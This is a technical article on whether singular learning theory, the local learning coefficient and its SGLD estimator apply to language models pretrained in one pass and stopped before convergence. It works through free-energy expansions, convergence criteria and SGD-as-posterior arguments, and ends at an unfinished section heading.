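# Bayesian asymptotics applied to neural networks trained for one epoch and stopped before convergence

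## Bayesian learning asymptotics and one-pass training

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that describes how Bayesian inference behaves as data accumulates, for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed it over more than two decades. Neural networks are such models, and researchers now use Watanabe's results to study how networks acquire internal structure during training, in language models of up to several billion parameters.

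The theorems concern Bayesian inference, which developers of large language models do not use to train them. Bayesian inference produces a probability distribution over all parameter settings, and the theorems describe how that distribution behaves as the number of examples goes to infinity. Training a language model produces a single parameter setting. An optimizer adjusts the parameters in small steps, usually using each piece of text once, and the run ends while the loss is still falling. It is unclear which of the theory's results, if any, apply to such a run.

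### Losses, the posterior and the free energy

A statistical model with parameters w, a list of d real numbers, assigns a probability p(x|w) to each example x. For a language model, x is a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and w is the list of the network's weights. The population loss L(w) is the expected value of −log p(x|w) over the true distribution of the data. Nobody can compute it exactly for text, so researchers use the empirical loss Lₙ(w), the average of −log p(x|w) over n examples.

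A Bayesian begins with a prior φ(w), a density that expresses which parameters are plausible before any data arrives. After n independent examples the posterior is

pₙ(w) ∝ φ(w) · exp(−n Lₙ(w)).

The exponential is the likelihood, the product of the probabilities the model gave to the n examples. Because the exponent multiplies the loss by n, small differences in loss become enormous differences in weight as n grows. If a parameter's empirical loss is 0.01 above the lowest, its likelihood is e times smaller than the best parameter's after 100 examples, and e¹⁰⁰ times smaller after 10,000.

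The free energy is minus the logarithm of the total:

Fₙ = −log ∫ φ(w) · exp(−n Lₙ(w)) dw.

The integral is the probability the model assigns to the whole dataset, averaged over the prior, so a low free energy means the model predicts the data well. Restricting the integral to one region of parameter space gives that region's local free energy. Of two regions, the one with the lower local free energy holds more of the posterior.

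Classical statistics has a formula for the free energy Fₙ when the best parameter w₀ is unique and the loss curves upward from it in every direction. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains that the posterior shrinks to a ball of radius about n^(−1/2) around w₀, and that this ball has prior volume of order n^(−d/2). Minus the logarithm of the volume is (d/2) log n, so each parameter adds half a log n to the free energy. Neural networks violate both conditions. For instance, if one column of a weight matrix is zero, the corresponding row of the preceding matrix can take any value without changing the output, so the best parameters form a surface along which the loss is flat.

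Watanabe's expansion covers this case:

Fₙ = n Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1).

Here w₀ is any parameter that minimizes the population loss, and the last term stays bounded in probability as n grows. The number λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. In the classical case λ = d/2 and m = 1, but λ is often much smaller in singular models. Watanabe proved that when the model class contains the true distribution, the expected excess loss of the Bayesian forecast, which averages predictions over the posterior, is λ/n to leading order.

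The expansion requires the loss to be an analytic function of the parameters and the model to have relatively finite variance. Under the second condition, all the best parameters give the same distribution, and the fluctuations of the log-likelihood ratio are bounded in terms of its mean. The condition holds automatically if some parameter reproduces the true distribution exactly. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) concede in *The Local Learning Coefficient* that it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data.

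### The learning coefficient as a volume exponent

The coefficient has a geometric definition that needs no Bayesian machinery. Fix a tolerance ε and measure the volume V(ε) of the parameters whose population loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so good parameters remain plentiful even at a strict tolerance. Lau and colleagues also put it in terms of information: when m = 1, halving an already small tolerance costs λ further bits to specify the set of acceptable parameters.

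Three losses in two parameters show how the exponent behaves.

The region where w₁² + w₂² < ε is a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1, which is d/2 for d = 2.

For w₁⁴ + w₂⁴, we can write each coordinate as ε^(1/4) times a new coordinate. The condition on the new coordinates no longer contains ε, and the change of scale contributes a factor of ε^(1/4) for each coordinate, so the area is proportional to ε^(1/2) and λ = 1/2. The minimum is still a single point, but the loss around it is flatter than in the quadratic case. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) add 1/4 to λ for a direction along which the loss rises as a fourth power, 1/2 for an ordinary quadratic direction, and nothing for an unused direction.

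For w₁²w₂⁴ on the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1, the loss vanishes along both axes. It is below ε where |w₁| < ε^(1/2)/w₂². If |w₂| is below ε^(1/4), every w₁ in the square qualifies, and for larger |w₂| the range of allowed w₁ narrows. The total area is 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The first term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/4. Because the loss is a product, the flatter factor sets the exponent, and the contributions of the two directions do not simply add. If the two factors are equally flat, as in w₁²w₂², the area is of order ε^(1/2) log(1/ε), which is the simplest case with m = 2.

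The free energy Fₙ can be estimated from the volume V. In the integral defining Fₙ, the factor exp(−n(L(w) − L(w₀))) is close to one where the excess loss is below 1/n and negligible where it is far above. The integral is therefore roughly exp(−nL(w₀)) times V(1/n), and V(1/n) is of order n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). Taking the negative logarithm gives the terms in λ and m. This sketch uses the population loss, but the actual integral contains the empirical loss. Watanabe's theorem covers the harder step of showing that sampling fluctuations near a singular minimum add only a bounded amount.

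### The local coefficient, its estimator and the sampler

A large network has many local minima with different losses. Lau and colleagues therefore restrict the volume count to a ball around one local minimum w₀, in which no point has lower population loss than w₀. The exponent in that ball is the local learning coefficient (LLC). If Watanabe's conditions hold inside the ball and no parameter there with the same population loss as w₀ has a smaller coefficient, the local free energy obeys the same expansion with the local λ and m.

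Suppose two such regions surround the minima u and v, where u has a loss 0.01 higher than v but an LLC lower by 10. Ignoring smaller terms, the free energy around u minus that around v is 0.01n − 10 log n, which is negative until n reaches about 9,100 and positive afterwards. The posterior therefore concentrates first around u and then moves to the more accurate v. Watanabe calls this competition internal model selection. When two solutions have equal loss, the posterior increasingly favors the one with the lower LLC as n grows, and *Patterning* (2026) uses the LLC in this role.

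Deriving λ by algebra is feasible only for a few families of models, so for real networks researchers estimate it by sampling. Lau and colleagues sample parameters from the density

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ Lₙ(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w₀‖²)

and compute

LLC estimate = nβ · (average of Lₙ over the samples − Lₙ(w₀)).

An inverse temperature β below one flattens the posterior. The recommended value is 1/log n, because Watanabe showed that the average loss at this temperature recovers the leading terms of the free energy. The product nβ, called the sampling scale, sets the weight of the loss relative to the other terms. The localization strength γ sets how strongly samples are pulled toward w₀, and this pull replaces the hard edge of the ball. Lau and colleagues conjecture that for suitable γ the pull leaves the coefficient unchanged.

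A single quadratic direction shows why the formula returns an exponent. If the loss is ½hw², with curvature h and no spring, the samples are Gaussian with variance 1/(nβh). The average loss is then 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2 for any curvature. With the spring, the contribution is ½ · nβh/(nβh + γ). Directions with curvature much greater than γ/(nβ) contribute about 1/2, and much flatter ones contribute almost nothing. At finite settings, the user's choice of γ and nβ therefore determines roughly how steep a direction must be to count in the estimate.

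The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. Starting at w₀, each update draws a minibatch of b examples and changes the current parameters w by

Δw = (η/2) · [ (nβ/b) · Σ ∇ log p(x|w) + γ(w₀ − w) ] + Gaussian noise of variance η,

where the sum runs over the minibatch and η is the step size. The gradient term pulls the parameters towards lower loss, the localization term pulls them back to the centre, and the noise keeps them from settling. After a burn-in period one averages the losses along the path.

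The best test of the estimator's accuracy uses deep linear networks, stacks of matrices with no nonlinearity between them, because their local learning coefficients (LLCs) are known from theory. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, recovered the theoretical values for networks of up to 100 million parameters. For language models, there are no known theoretical values to check against. Researchers have since applied LLC methods to Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters, but Ji and colleagues report that under standard localization the sampler moves each weight by several times its own magnitude and changes the model's predictions. Daniel Murfet, who helped develop the estimator, told Filan in the interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that the absolute values for language models are most likely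 wrong, and that changes in the estimate over training deserve more trust.

### How a language model is pretrained

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. For each batch of text, the optimizer computes the average negative log-probability the model gave to the actual next tokens, then moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. Each new batch normally contains text the model has not yet seen. The common optimizer, AdamW, scales the step for each weight using running averages of its past gradients and also shrinks the weights slightly. The run in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) used 7.1 trillion tokens in batches of 4,096 sequences of 4,096 tokens each, or about 420,000 updates. One of the smaller runs in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) covers 10 billion tokens in a single pass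 through its data stream.

When each batch is fresh and drawn representatively from the source, its loss is an unbiased estimate of the population loss at the current weights, and its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the population gradient. The optimizer does not reduce the loss on a fixed set of examples by training on them repeatedly.

The learning rate, or step size, rises during a short warmup. Under a cosine schedule, it then declines along a curve whose length the developers must fix in advance. Many recent runs instead use a warmup-stable-decay schedule, which holds the rate constant for most of training and lowers it only at the end. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil language model, explains that this schedule is practical because a short decay can finish the run from any checkpoint in the stable stage.

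Training usually ends when a budget of tokens, time or money runs out. The Agaram developers had a cap of 5,000 US dollars and spent about 4,765 on pretraining. Instella's loss was still falling steadily when its run ended, at roughly 1.7. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that the loss curve was still fairly steep after some 20 trillion tokens of stable training and a decay stage, and that the developers then added about 1.6 trillion tokens at a low constant learning rate. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), benchmark scores kept improving throughout a decay phase of 400 billion tokens. Training on the data only once is mainly the practice of developers who have plenty of it. *SHARE* (2026) describes models for the social sciences and humanities built from a restricted corpus, with two passes planned for the larger model.

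### Three premises that fail

Bayesian asymptotic results require that the point under study is a local minimum, that the sample size n is defined and large for the model, and that the parameters follow the posterior. Training for one epoch and stopping before convergence breaks all three premises.

The LLC is defined only at a local minimum of the population loss. Where the loss still has a slope, about half of any small ball around the current weights has lower loss than the centre. The parameters with loss below L(w₀) + ε fill at least that half however small ε becomes, so their volume does not shrink to zero with ε and yields no exponent. Levine points out the same difficulty at saddle points, where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead down. The estimator returns a number at any parameter, but what it measures away from a minimum needs a separate analysis. In tests on deep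 linear networks, the estimates stayed accurate at centres that gradient descent found, but those networks trained on synthetic data that they could fit exactly, so the tests do not establish what the estimator measures away from a minimum.

In Bayesian inference, n is the size of the dataset being conditioned on. For Instella, n could be the 7.1 trillion tokens, the 1.7 billion sequences or the 420,000 updates, and the training procedure doesn't determine which. Lau and colleagues faced the same problem in their one-pass example, a transformer with 3.4 million parameters trained on about five million sequences. They estimated its LLC at β = 1/log(100), where 100 is also the number of sequences in one training batch. The estimates were stable over ten training runs and were a small fraction of the parameter count, but their stability doesn't show whether this value of β was the right one.

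Even if n is agreed on, whether it counts as large depends on the model. The remainder in Watanabe's expansion stays bounded as n grows only for a fixed model. In the classical case, it contains half the logarithm of the determinant of the curvature matrix, which is a sum of d logarithms. With billions of parameters, the remainder can be comparable in size to the λ log n term. Murfet similarly told Filan that without knowledge of the lower-order terms there could be "all sorts of shenanigans going on", and the predicted jumps between regions need not occur even in toy systems.

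One well-known argument supports the premise that the parameters follow the posterior. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) restates the argument that, with small steps and small batches, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) approximates a diffusion whose equilibrium is a tempered posterior (a posterior at a different temperature). The derivation assumes that batches come from a fixed training set much larger than a batch, and that the covariance of the gradient noise changes slowly as the parameters move. It also describes only where the process ends up after running long enough under constant conditions. A pretraining run does not revisit a fixed training set, changes its learning rate during training, and stops before convergence. Levine summarises the theory as exact for Bayesian learning and "not directly for stochastic gradient descent".

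### Why researchers apply the theory anyway

In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that SGD does not necessarily find the parameters with the highest posterior probability. They defend applying the theory to SGD because empirical work on deep networks has found it "a useful guide towards an understanding of the principles" by which internal structure develops. They also state a hypothesis that would justify this use, that the solutions SGD favours at step t resemble those the posterior favours at some n that grows with t. In support, they cite experiments by Carroll and colleagues on small transformers that learn linear regression from examples in their input. Training first approached a general solution with a lower estimated LLC and later converged to a memorizing solution with a higher one, which is the order that internal model selection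 predicts. Lau and colleagues are more cautious, writing that the LLC's role in determining which solutions learning favours is rigorous only for Bayesian learning, "but we suspect it also applies for learning with SGD".

Murfet gave Filan a weaker justification that may be easier to defend. Nobody will ever sample the posterior of a large network accurately, but the LLC may depend on a few robust features of the posterior that a crude sampler can still detect. On this view, the optimizer need not behave like Bayesian inference, because the posterior is used to probe the loss landscape around the weights that training produced.

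Current practice has moved towards Bayesian analysis of parameters that need not be minima. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) attach a "local Bayesian model" to any parameter on the training trajectory, using a Gaussian centred on that parameter as the prior. They trained a transformer with 15 million parameters on grids of occupied and empty sites in which a connected path of occupied sites runs from bottom to top. By sampling around checkpoints throughout training, they measured how the loss near each checkpoint responds to a change in the density of occupied sites, and inferred that sparser grids make the path rule easier to learn. They then retrained the network on data weighted towards sparse grids, and it learned the rule faster.

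## What it means for training to have converged

A training run can be said to have converged in five senses. The parameters may be at a critical point, where the gradient of the population loss is zero. They may be at a local minimum. The loss may have stopped falling. The parameters may have a stationary distribution, which further training steps leave unchanged. Or that distribution may be the Bayesian posterior. None of these conditions guarantees the next. The LLC requires a local minimum and Watanabe's theorems require the posterior, but people usually judge convergence from a loss curve.

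A zero gradient does not imply a minimum. The loss w₁² − w₂² has zero gradient at the origin but falls in both directions along w₂, so the origin is a saddle.

Training may reach a local minimum with most of the decrease in loss still to come. If the minimum is shallow, noise in the minibatch gradients eventually carries the parameters over the surrounding ridge, and the loss falls again on the other side.

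The loss can also stop falling while the parameters keep moving indefinitely. Suppose the loss on one example is ½w₁² + ξw₂, where ξ varies randomly across examples with mean zero, so the population loss is ½w₁². SGD brings both w₁ and the population loss to zero, but every step moves w₂ by a random amount. The variance of w₂ grows in proportion to the number of steps, so no stationary distribution exists. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) makes the weaker assumption that time averages of the loss converge, because the weights cannot generally be expected to have a unique long-run distribution.

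A stationary distribution need not be a posterior. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, ran gradient descent on the function 100 sin θ₁ sin θ₂. With a learning rate of 0.01, the parameters settled at a minimum. With a rate of 0.04, which is above the stability limit of 0.02, they kept jumping among a few points. Weighting those points by how often the parameters visit them gives a stationary distribution, but a posterior with a smooth prior never puts all its mass on a few points.

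In that cycle the gradient is never zero, so a run can also meet a later condition while failing an earlier one. Zhang and colleagues found something similar in real networks when they trained an image classifier on ImageNet and a language model, Transformer-XL, on Wikipedia text. In both cases the training loss levelled off while the norm of the gradient over the full training set stayed well above zero. Extending one image run to 300 epochs didn't shrink it. On CIFAR-10, a smaller image dataset, the gradient did go to zero. These were multi-epoch runs, so they are weak evidence about pretraining today, but they show that a flat loss curve doesn't imply a critical point.

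### What language-model runs show

In one-pass pretraining, the loss is usually still falling when training stops. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens without repeating a document, and measured its loss throughout on a fixed set of held-out text. The held-out loss was 2.63 after 200 billion tokens, 2.59 after 350 billion and 2.58 at the end, and it fell between every pair of reported checkpoints. A power law in the number of tokens, with exponent 0.050, fits the curve reasonably well, but the data are not enough to identify a floor for the loss. The fit also looks unsafe to extrapolate, because the fitted curve drops by 0.09 between 200 and 400 billion tokens, while the measured loss dropped by only 0.05.

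When training stopped, the same model's value matrices were still growing, but its query and key matrices had stopped growing before 180 billion tokens, and the norm of its input embeddings had barely changed since about 250 billion. A constant norm is weak evidence that weights have stopped changing, since a weight vector can keep changing direction while its length stays the same.

Developers also log the gradient norm, which looks like a direct test for a critical point. It isn't one, because they log the gradient of a minibatch. If C is the covariance of single-example gradients and b is the batch size, the expected squared norm is

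‖∇L(w)‖² + tr(C)/b,

and the second term remains when the first is zero. After warmup, the median norm in the OPEN-1B run was 0.128, and that number alone doesn't reveal how much of it is slope.

The trend over time is hard to read too. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, trained a language model with 120 million parameters on 200 billion tokens and saw the gradient norm more than double towards the end. The explanation involves normalization layers, which make a layer's output independent of the overall scale of its weights w. The gradient g is then perpendicular to w, so each SGD step with learning rate η adds η²‖g‖² to the squared length of w. Weight decay of strength κ removes about 2ηκ‖w‖². The two balance when

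‖g‖/‖w‖ = √(2κ/η).

As the schedule lowers η, the balance point rises. A tenfold cut raises it by a factor of about 3.2, although the weights may not have time to reach it. Defazio derived a similar balance for AdamW under further approximations, and rescaling the weight decay with the learning rate removed most of the increase.

The trend in the gradient norm varies between runs. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) reports that the gradient norm of a Portuguese language model held steady at a constant learning rate and declined during the final decay, and interprets the decline as a sign of convergence. In *ScheduleFree+* (2026), the norm more than doubled with a weight decay of 0.05 and was more stable with 0.002. If an optimizer setting can change the trend this much, the trend doesn't measure the distance to a critical point. There may not even be a critical point to approach. *Understanding the unstable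 convergence of gradient descent* (2022) proves that a loss with a weight-decay penalty has no critical point where scale-free weights are nonzero, because shrinking those weights lowers the penalty without changing the predictions.

Lowering the learning rate is a more informative test. If the parameters were already at the bottom of the loss, smaller steps would not lower it further. *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (2026) reports that under the warmup-stable-decay schedule, the loss falls slowly while the rate is constant and sharply once the rate drops. According to *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), the faster improvement begins as soon as the decay does, whereas under a cosine schedule improvement slows near the end.

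A common explanation, from Wen and colleagues, compares the loss surface to a river valley. At a high learning rate the parameters bounce between the steep walls while drifting slowly downstream, and at a low rate they sink to the valley floor. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) plots the loss around checkpoints from the decay stage and shows a valley running along the overall direction of travel. These plots are two-dimensional slices through a space of very many dimensions, so they illustrate the explanation more than they test it. Part of the drop in loss can also come from the data. *MiniLingua* (2025), which describes a small model for European languages, attributes the model's sharp fall in loss to the larger share of high-quality text used during the decay.

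"Compute-optimal" refers to the best division of a fixed computing budget between model size and data, and does not mean fully trained. The 2022 Chinchilla study put that division at about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers now go far past this ratio because small models are cheaper to run. In a survey of 257 base models in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026), the median for dense models was about 6,800 tokens per parameter below one billion parameters, 1,040 between one and ten billion, and 210 between ten and 100 billion.

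Training beyond the compute-optimal number of tokens still lowers the loss. In *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026), a transformer with 238 million parameters had a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 14.65 after 12.5 billion tokens, which is 2.5 times the compute-optimal amount. After 100 billion tokens, the perplexity was 12.15, a fall of 0.19 in the loss. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that, for a recurrent alternative to the transformer, the exponent of the power law relating loss to compute stays the same at ratios of tokens to parameters far above the compute-optimal one.

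### When SGD samples from a posterior

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out the distribution that SGD reaches if it runs long enough at a constant learning rate. They assume that

- the noise in the minibatch gradient is Gaussian, with covariance C/b;
- C is the same throughout the region that the parameters explore;
- the steps are small enough for a continuous-time equation to approximate them;
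- the parameters stay where the loss is a quadratic bowl, ½wᵀHw plus a constant, with positive curvature in every direction.

The result follows from tracking the covariance Σ of the parameters through one step. The update replaces w by w − η(Hw + noise), which turns Σ into (I − ηH)Σ(I − ηH) + (η²/b)C. In a stationary distribution the covariance is the same before and after the step. Setting the two equal and dropping the term ηHΣηH, which is small when the steps are, leaves

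HΣ + ΣH = (η/b)C.

Along a single direction with curvature h and per-example gradient noise variance c, the stationary distribution of SGD with learning rate η and batch size b has variance ηc/(2bh). The posterior for n examples with the same quadratic loss has variance 1/(nh), if the loss includes the prior. Both distributions are proportional to exp(−L/T), where L is the loss and T is a temperature equal to ηc/(2b) for SGD and 1/n for the posterior. Doubling the learning rate or halving the batch size therefore doubles the temperature of SGD.

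When there is more than one direction, a single temperature exists only if the noise is equally strong in all of them. Chaudhari and Soatto proved more generally that the stationary distribution of SGD has the training loss in its exponent if and only if the gradient noise is isotropic, a result that *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) restates. But in the textbook case, where the model class contains the true distribution, C equals H at the optimum. The equation then gives Σ = (η/2b)I, so the stationary distribution is equally wide in every direction. The posterior is wide in flat directions and narrow in steep ones, so plain SGD does not match its shape even in this case.

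Mandt and colleagues derive the constant learning rate that brings the stationary distribution of SGD closest to the posterior. It is 2bd/(n tr C), where b is the batch size, d is the number of parameters, n is the number of training examples and C is the covariance of the gradient noise. Exact agreement requires multiplying the gradient by a matrix proportional to the inverse of C, which is impractical for a large network. Adding momentum changes the temperature of the stationary distribution but not its shape.

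The formula for the best learning rate also shows how little one pass achieves. A pass takes n/b steps, and a displacement in a direction with curvature h shrinks by a factor of e in about 1/(ηh) steps, its decay time. At the best rate, one pass therefore lasts 2h/c̄ decay times, where c̄ is the average noise variance per direction. If C equals H, that is two decay times in a direction of average curvature and 0.02 in a direction a hundred times flatter. A higher rate would speed up the decay but produce a hotter distribution than the posterior. Mandt and colleagues reach a compatible limit with a different argument, that no sampler based on minibatch gradients yields more than one useful sample per pass through the data.

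On a linear regression problem, the predicted covariance closely matched the measured covariance. In the flat directions of a neural network, where h is zero, the predicted variance is infinite, as it was for w₂ above. The web tutorial *Stochastic Gradient Descent Distribution versus Posterior* tests the theory on a small singular model, a mixture of two bell curves in which the mixing weight and the position of one curve are unknown. The theory predicts that the SGD cloud will be centred at the best-fitting parameters, 0.49 and 0.14, but the actual centre was at 0.31 and 0.20. The tutorial also reports predicted variances about ten times too large, mostly because its formula omits the learning rate, which was 0.1. The displaced centre is therefore better evidence against the Gaussian theory than the variances are.

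The theory applies only once SGD has reached its stationary distribution. Mandt and colleagues distinguish an early search for an optimum, a fairly direct approach to it, and a final stage in which SGD samples from that distribution. They write that "it is hard to say anything general about the behavior" during the search. Later work on the temperature also assumes stationarity. In *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2025), the ratio of learning rate to batch size acts as a temperature in the stationary solution, "assuming that it exists". *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) instead infers the temperature from how SGD at a fixed learning rate trades training loss against the entropy of the weights, which also requires stationary behaviour.

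One part of the Gaussian result seems to carry over to language models. The average excess loss in a direction is half the curvature times the variance, which equals ηc/(4b) because the curvature cancels. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025) derives the same proportionality to the learning rate for SGD and for descent that uses only the sign of the gradient, which resembles Adam. Lowering the learning rate therefore reduces the loss in every direction that has equilibrated, which accounts for the sudden improvement when the rate decays. *Mpemba Effect in Large-Language Model Training Dynamics* (Liu and Hu, 2025) analyses a loss valley in which the steep directions equilibrate quickly and the flat ones control the continuing descent. A run can then be in equilibrium in the steep directions while still far from it in the flat ones.

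### Late SGD as diffusion in a porous medium

In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026) start from how far the weights travel rather than from a quadratic approximation to the loss. In ordinary Brownian motion, the typical distance from the start grows as the square root of time. Late in training, they measured slower growth, as t^(1/k) with k above 2, like that of particles spreading through a porous material. In their model, the weights are the particle and the pores are regions of low loss around degenerate critical points.

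Two quantities describe the medium. The LLC, λ, measures how much low-loss volume lies nearby. The spectral dimension s measures how fast SGD spreads into it, with the volume visited by time t growing as t^(s/2). A relation from the physics of disordered materials links them to the travel exponent: k = 2λ/s. Crossing a distance ξ then takes a time of about ξ^k. A diffusion coefficient is a distance squared divided by a time, so at the scale ξ

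D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/s).

This diffusion and the gradient both change the probability density of the weights. If the density eventually stops changing, and D is roughly constant within a region, the density there is proportional to exp(−Lₙ(w)/D), with the learning rate set to one. The posterior is then proportional to the prior times this density raised to the power nD, so SGD samples from a tempered posterior, at temperature D instead of 1/n. The theory corrects for accessibility by making the temperature depend on λ and s, since SGD concentrates more heavily than the posterior in the regions it can reach.

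A lower LLC means faster diffusion when the scale ξ is above one and slower diffusion when it is below one, so the choice of ξ affects even the direction of the correction. Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose ξ by comparing the predicted distribution of SGD solutions with the observed one. They trained 500 copies of a small network for 200 epochs on 512 points from a two-dimensional toy dataset, discarded the runs that had not converged, and approximated the posterior with SGLD started from the best SGD solutions. With ξ = 0.5, the corrected shares of solutions in each cluster almost equalled the posterior's. This is encouraging for a theory of converged runs, but the test was lenient because it used a fitted parameter and only a handful of clusters. Their evidence from language models concerns only the distance travelled. They trained three small pretrained models for 1,000 more steps and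 found that a power law fitted the displacement well.

The abstract says that the result describes the steady state of SGD "(if it exists)", and a run that stops early has not reached one. If the parameters had a stationary distribution, the expected population loss would be the same at every later step. The held-out loss of OPEN-1B was still falling when training ended, and its learning rate had been changing since the start, so the weights had no fixed distribution to settle into. The runs in *Almost Bayesian* may not have reached a steady state either. Under a stationary distribution, the average distance from the starting point is constant, but the measured distance kept growing. Hennick and De Baerdemacker show that even a small steady drift rules out a stationary distribution, and they leave open how long SGD takes to equilibrate.

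The claim could be defended as a local one, since the weights may equilibrate within a region while moving slowly from one region to the next. Liu and Hu's valley analysis makes this plausible for the steep directions, where the loss is close to quadratic and each direction contributes the classical 1/2 to the learning coefficient. But the flat directions, which make the model singular, equilibrate last.

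### Loss differences below the noise

Another argument is meant to work without a true minimum. At temperature T, SGD visits two parameters about equally often if their losses differ by much less than T. Such parameters are effectively interchangeable for the optimizer, as exactly equivalent parameters are in a singular model. On this view, accuracy and volume begin to compete once the loss reaches the noise floor set by the learning rate and batch size. This competition depends on the volume of parameters whose loss is within about T of that floor, not on the limit of zero tolerance.

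This picture of pretraining is more realistic than one in which the weights reach an exact minimum, and it fits the fall in loss when the learning rate decays. But it changes the quantity under study. For example, with the loss δw² + w⁴ and a small positive δ, the volume of good parameters scales as ε^(1/2) at tolerances ε far below δ², so the learning coefficient is 1/2. At tolerances far above δ², the volume scales as ε^(1/4). A noisy optimizer would behave as if the coefficient were 1/4, although Watanabe's theorem would give 1/2.

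Noise doesn't hide a persistent slope for long. With learning rate η, batch size b and per-example gradient variance c, a slope g moves the parameter by ηgt over t steps, while noise moves it by about η√(ct/b). The slope's effect is larger once t exceeds c/(bg²). If the noise in each minibatch gradient is 100 times the slope, that takes 10,000 steps, and the OPEN-1B run had about 81,000. Noise therefore hides a small difference in loss only if the parameters can move back and forth across it. Along a valley that keeps descending, these small differences add up to the progress seen in the loss curve.

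## The free energy around a point that is not a minimum

At the parameters w\* of a checkpoint from an unfinished run, the population loss L usually has a nonzero gradient g. Close to w\*, the loss is approximately L(w\*) + g·(w − w\*). Watanabe's expansion cannot be centred on such a point, and the formulas that replace it have logarithmic terms that depend mostly on the choice of neighbourhood around w\*.

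### The volume exponent

The downhill half of any small ball around w\* has lower loss than w\*, so the volume V(ε) tends to a positive constant as ε goes to zero. The exponent of ε would therefore be zero for a network of any size trained on any data, so it carries no information about the model.

Treating the zero as a very low learning coefficient λ leads to false conclusions. In *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, Muta and Imaizumi (2026) prove that the matrix of second derivatives at a local minimum has rank at most 2λ. This bound does not apply to the loss w₁ + w₂² at the origin, because the loss has a nonzero slope there. Applying it anyway with λ = 0 would imply that the second-derivative matrix is zero, when its rank is actually one.

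Changing the definition of the volume doesn't help much. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) counts parameters whose loss is within ε of the loss at w\*, in either direction. At a local minimum this gives the same volume as before, because no nearby parameter has a lower loss. Where the gradient g is nonzero, it gives a slab of thickness 2ε/|g|, whose volume is proportional to ε, so the exponent is one for every model. Measuring the loss from the lowest value in the neighbourhood does give an exponent, and the next two calculations show what it depends on. Muta and Imaizumi define the coefficient of a whole compact set this way, but they still require a local minimum for the local coefficient at a point.

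The statistical part of the theory also fails. It assumes relatively finite variance, which means that the average square of the log-likelihood ratio is at most a positive constant times the average log-likelihood ratio. At a parameter with lower loss than w\*, the average log-likelihood ratio is negative but the average square cannot be, so the assumption fails.

### A ball

Suppose the loss is exactly linear on a ball of radius r around w\* and the prior is constant there. As in the earlier sketch of Watanabe's formula, we can use the population loss in place of the empirical loss. The local free energy is then

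F = −log ∫ exp(−nL(w)) dw,

with the integral over the ball, up to a constant from the prior.

The lowest loss in the ball is L(w\*) − r|g|, at the boundary point directly downhill. Let s be the distance of a parameter from the plane that touches the ball there. Its loss is L(w\*) − r|g| + |g|s. The slice of the ball at distance s is a ball of dimension d − 1 and radius √(s(2r − s)), which is close to √(2rs) for small s, so its volume is proportional to s^((d−1)/2). Up to a constant factor, the integral is therefore

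exp(−n(L(w\*) − r|g|)) · ∫ s^((d−1)/2) exp(−n|g|s) ds.

Substituting s = x/(n|g|) takes a factor of (n|g|)^(−(d+1)/2) outside the integral and leaves a constant. Hence

F = n(L(w\*) − r|g|) + ((d+1)/2) log n + O(1).

The first term contains the loss at the boundary, and the centre matters only through its distance from that boundary. The sampled parameters concentrate in a thin cap at the downhill end, with an average s of (d+1)/(2n|g|). The coefficient (d+1)/2 is larger than d/2, the maximum for an interior minimum.

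The extra half comes from the direction of the slope. *Tail decay for the distribution of the endpoint of a directed polymer* (2012) reviews Laplace's method, the standard way to approximate such integrals, and gives the two one-dimensional cases. An ordinary interior minimum contributes a factor of order n^(−1/2), and a boundary minimum with a slope contributes 1/n. In the ball, one direction has the slope and the other d − 1 run along the boundary, which gives 1 + (d−1)/2. *Multivariate Laplace approximation with estimated error and application to limit theorems* (Kolokoltsov and Lapinski, 2015) proves the general version with explicit error bounds. In its theorem, the distribution is exponential in the inward direction and normal in the others.

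The coefficient is (d+1)/2 for every smooth loss with a non-zero gradient, whatever the loss's curvature, if the ball is small enough. Moving a small distance v along the sphere raises the linear part of the loss by |g|v²/(2r), because the sphere curves back uphill. When r is small, this increase outweighs the effect of the loss's own curvature.

### A cube

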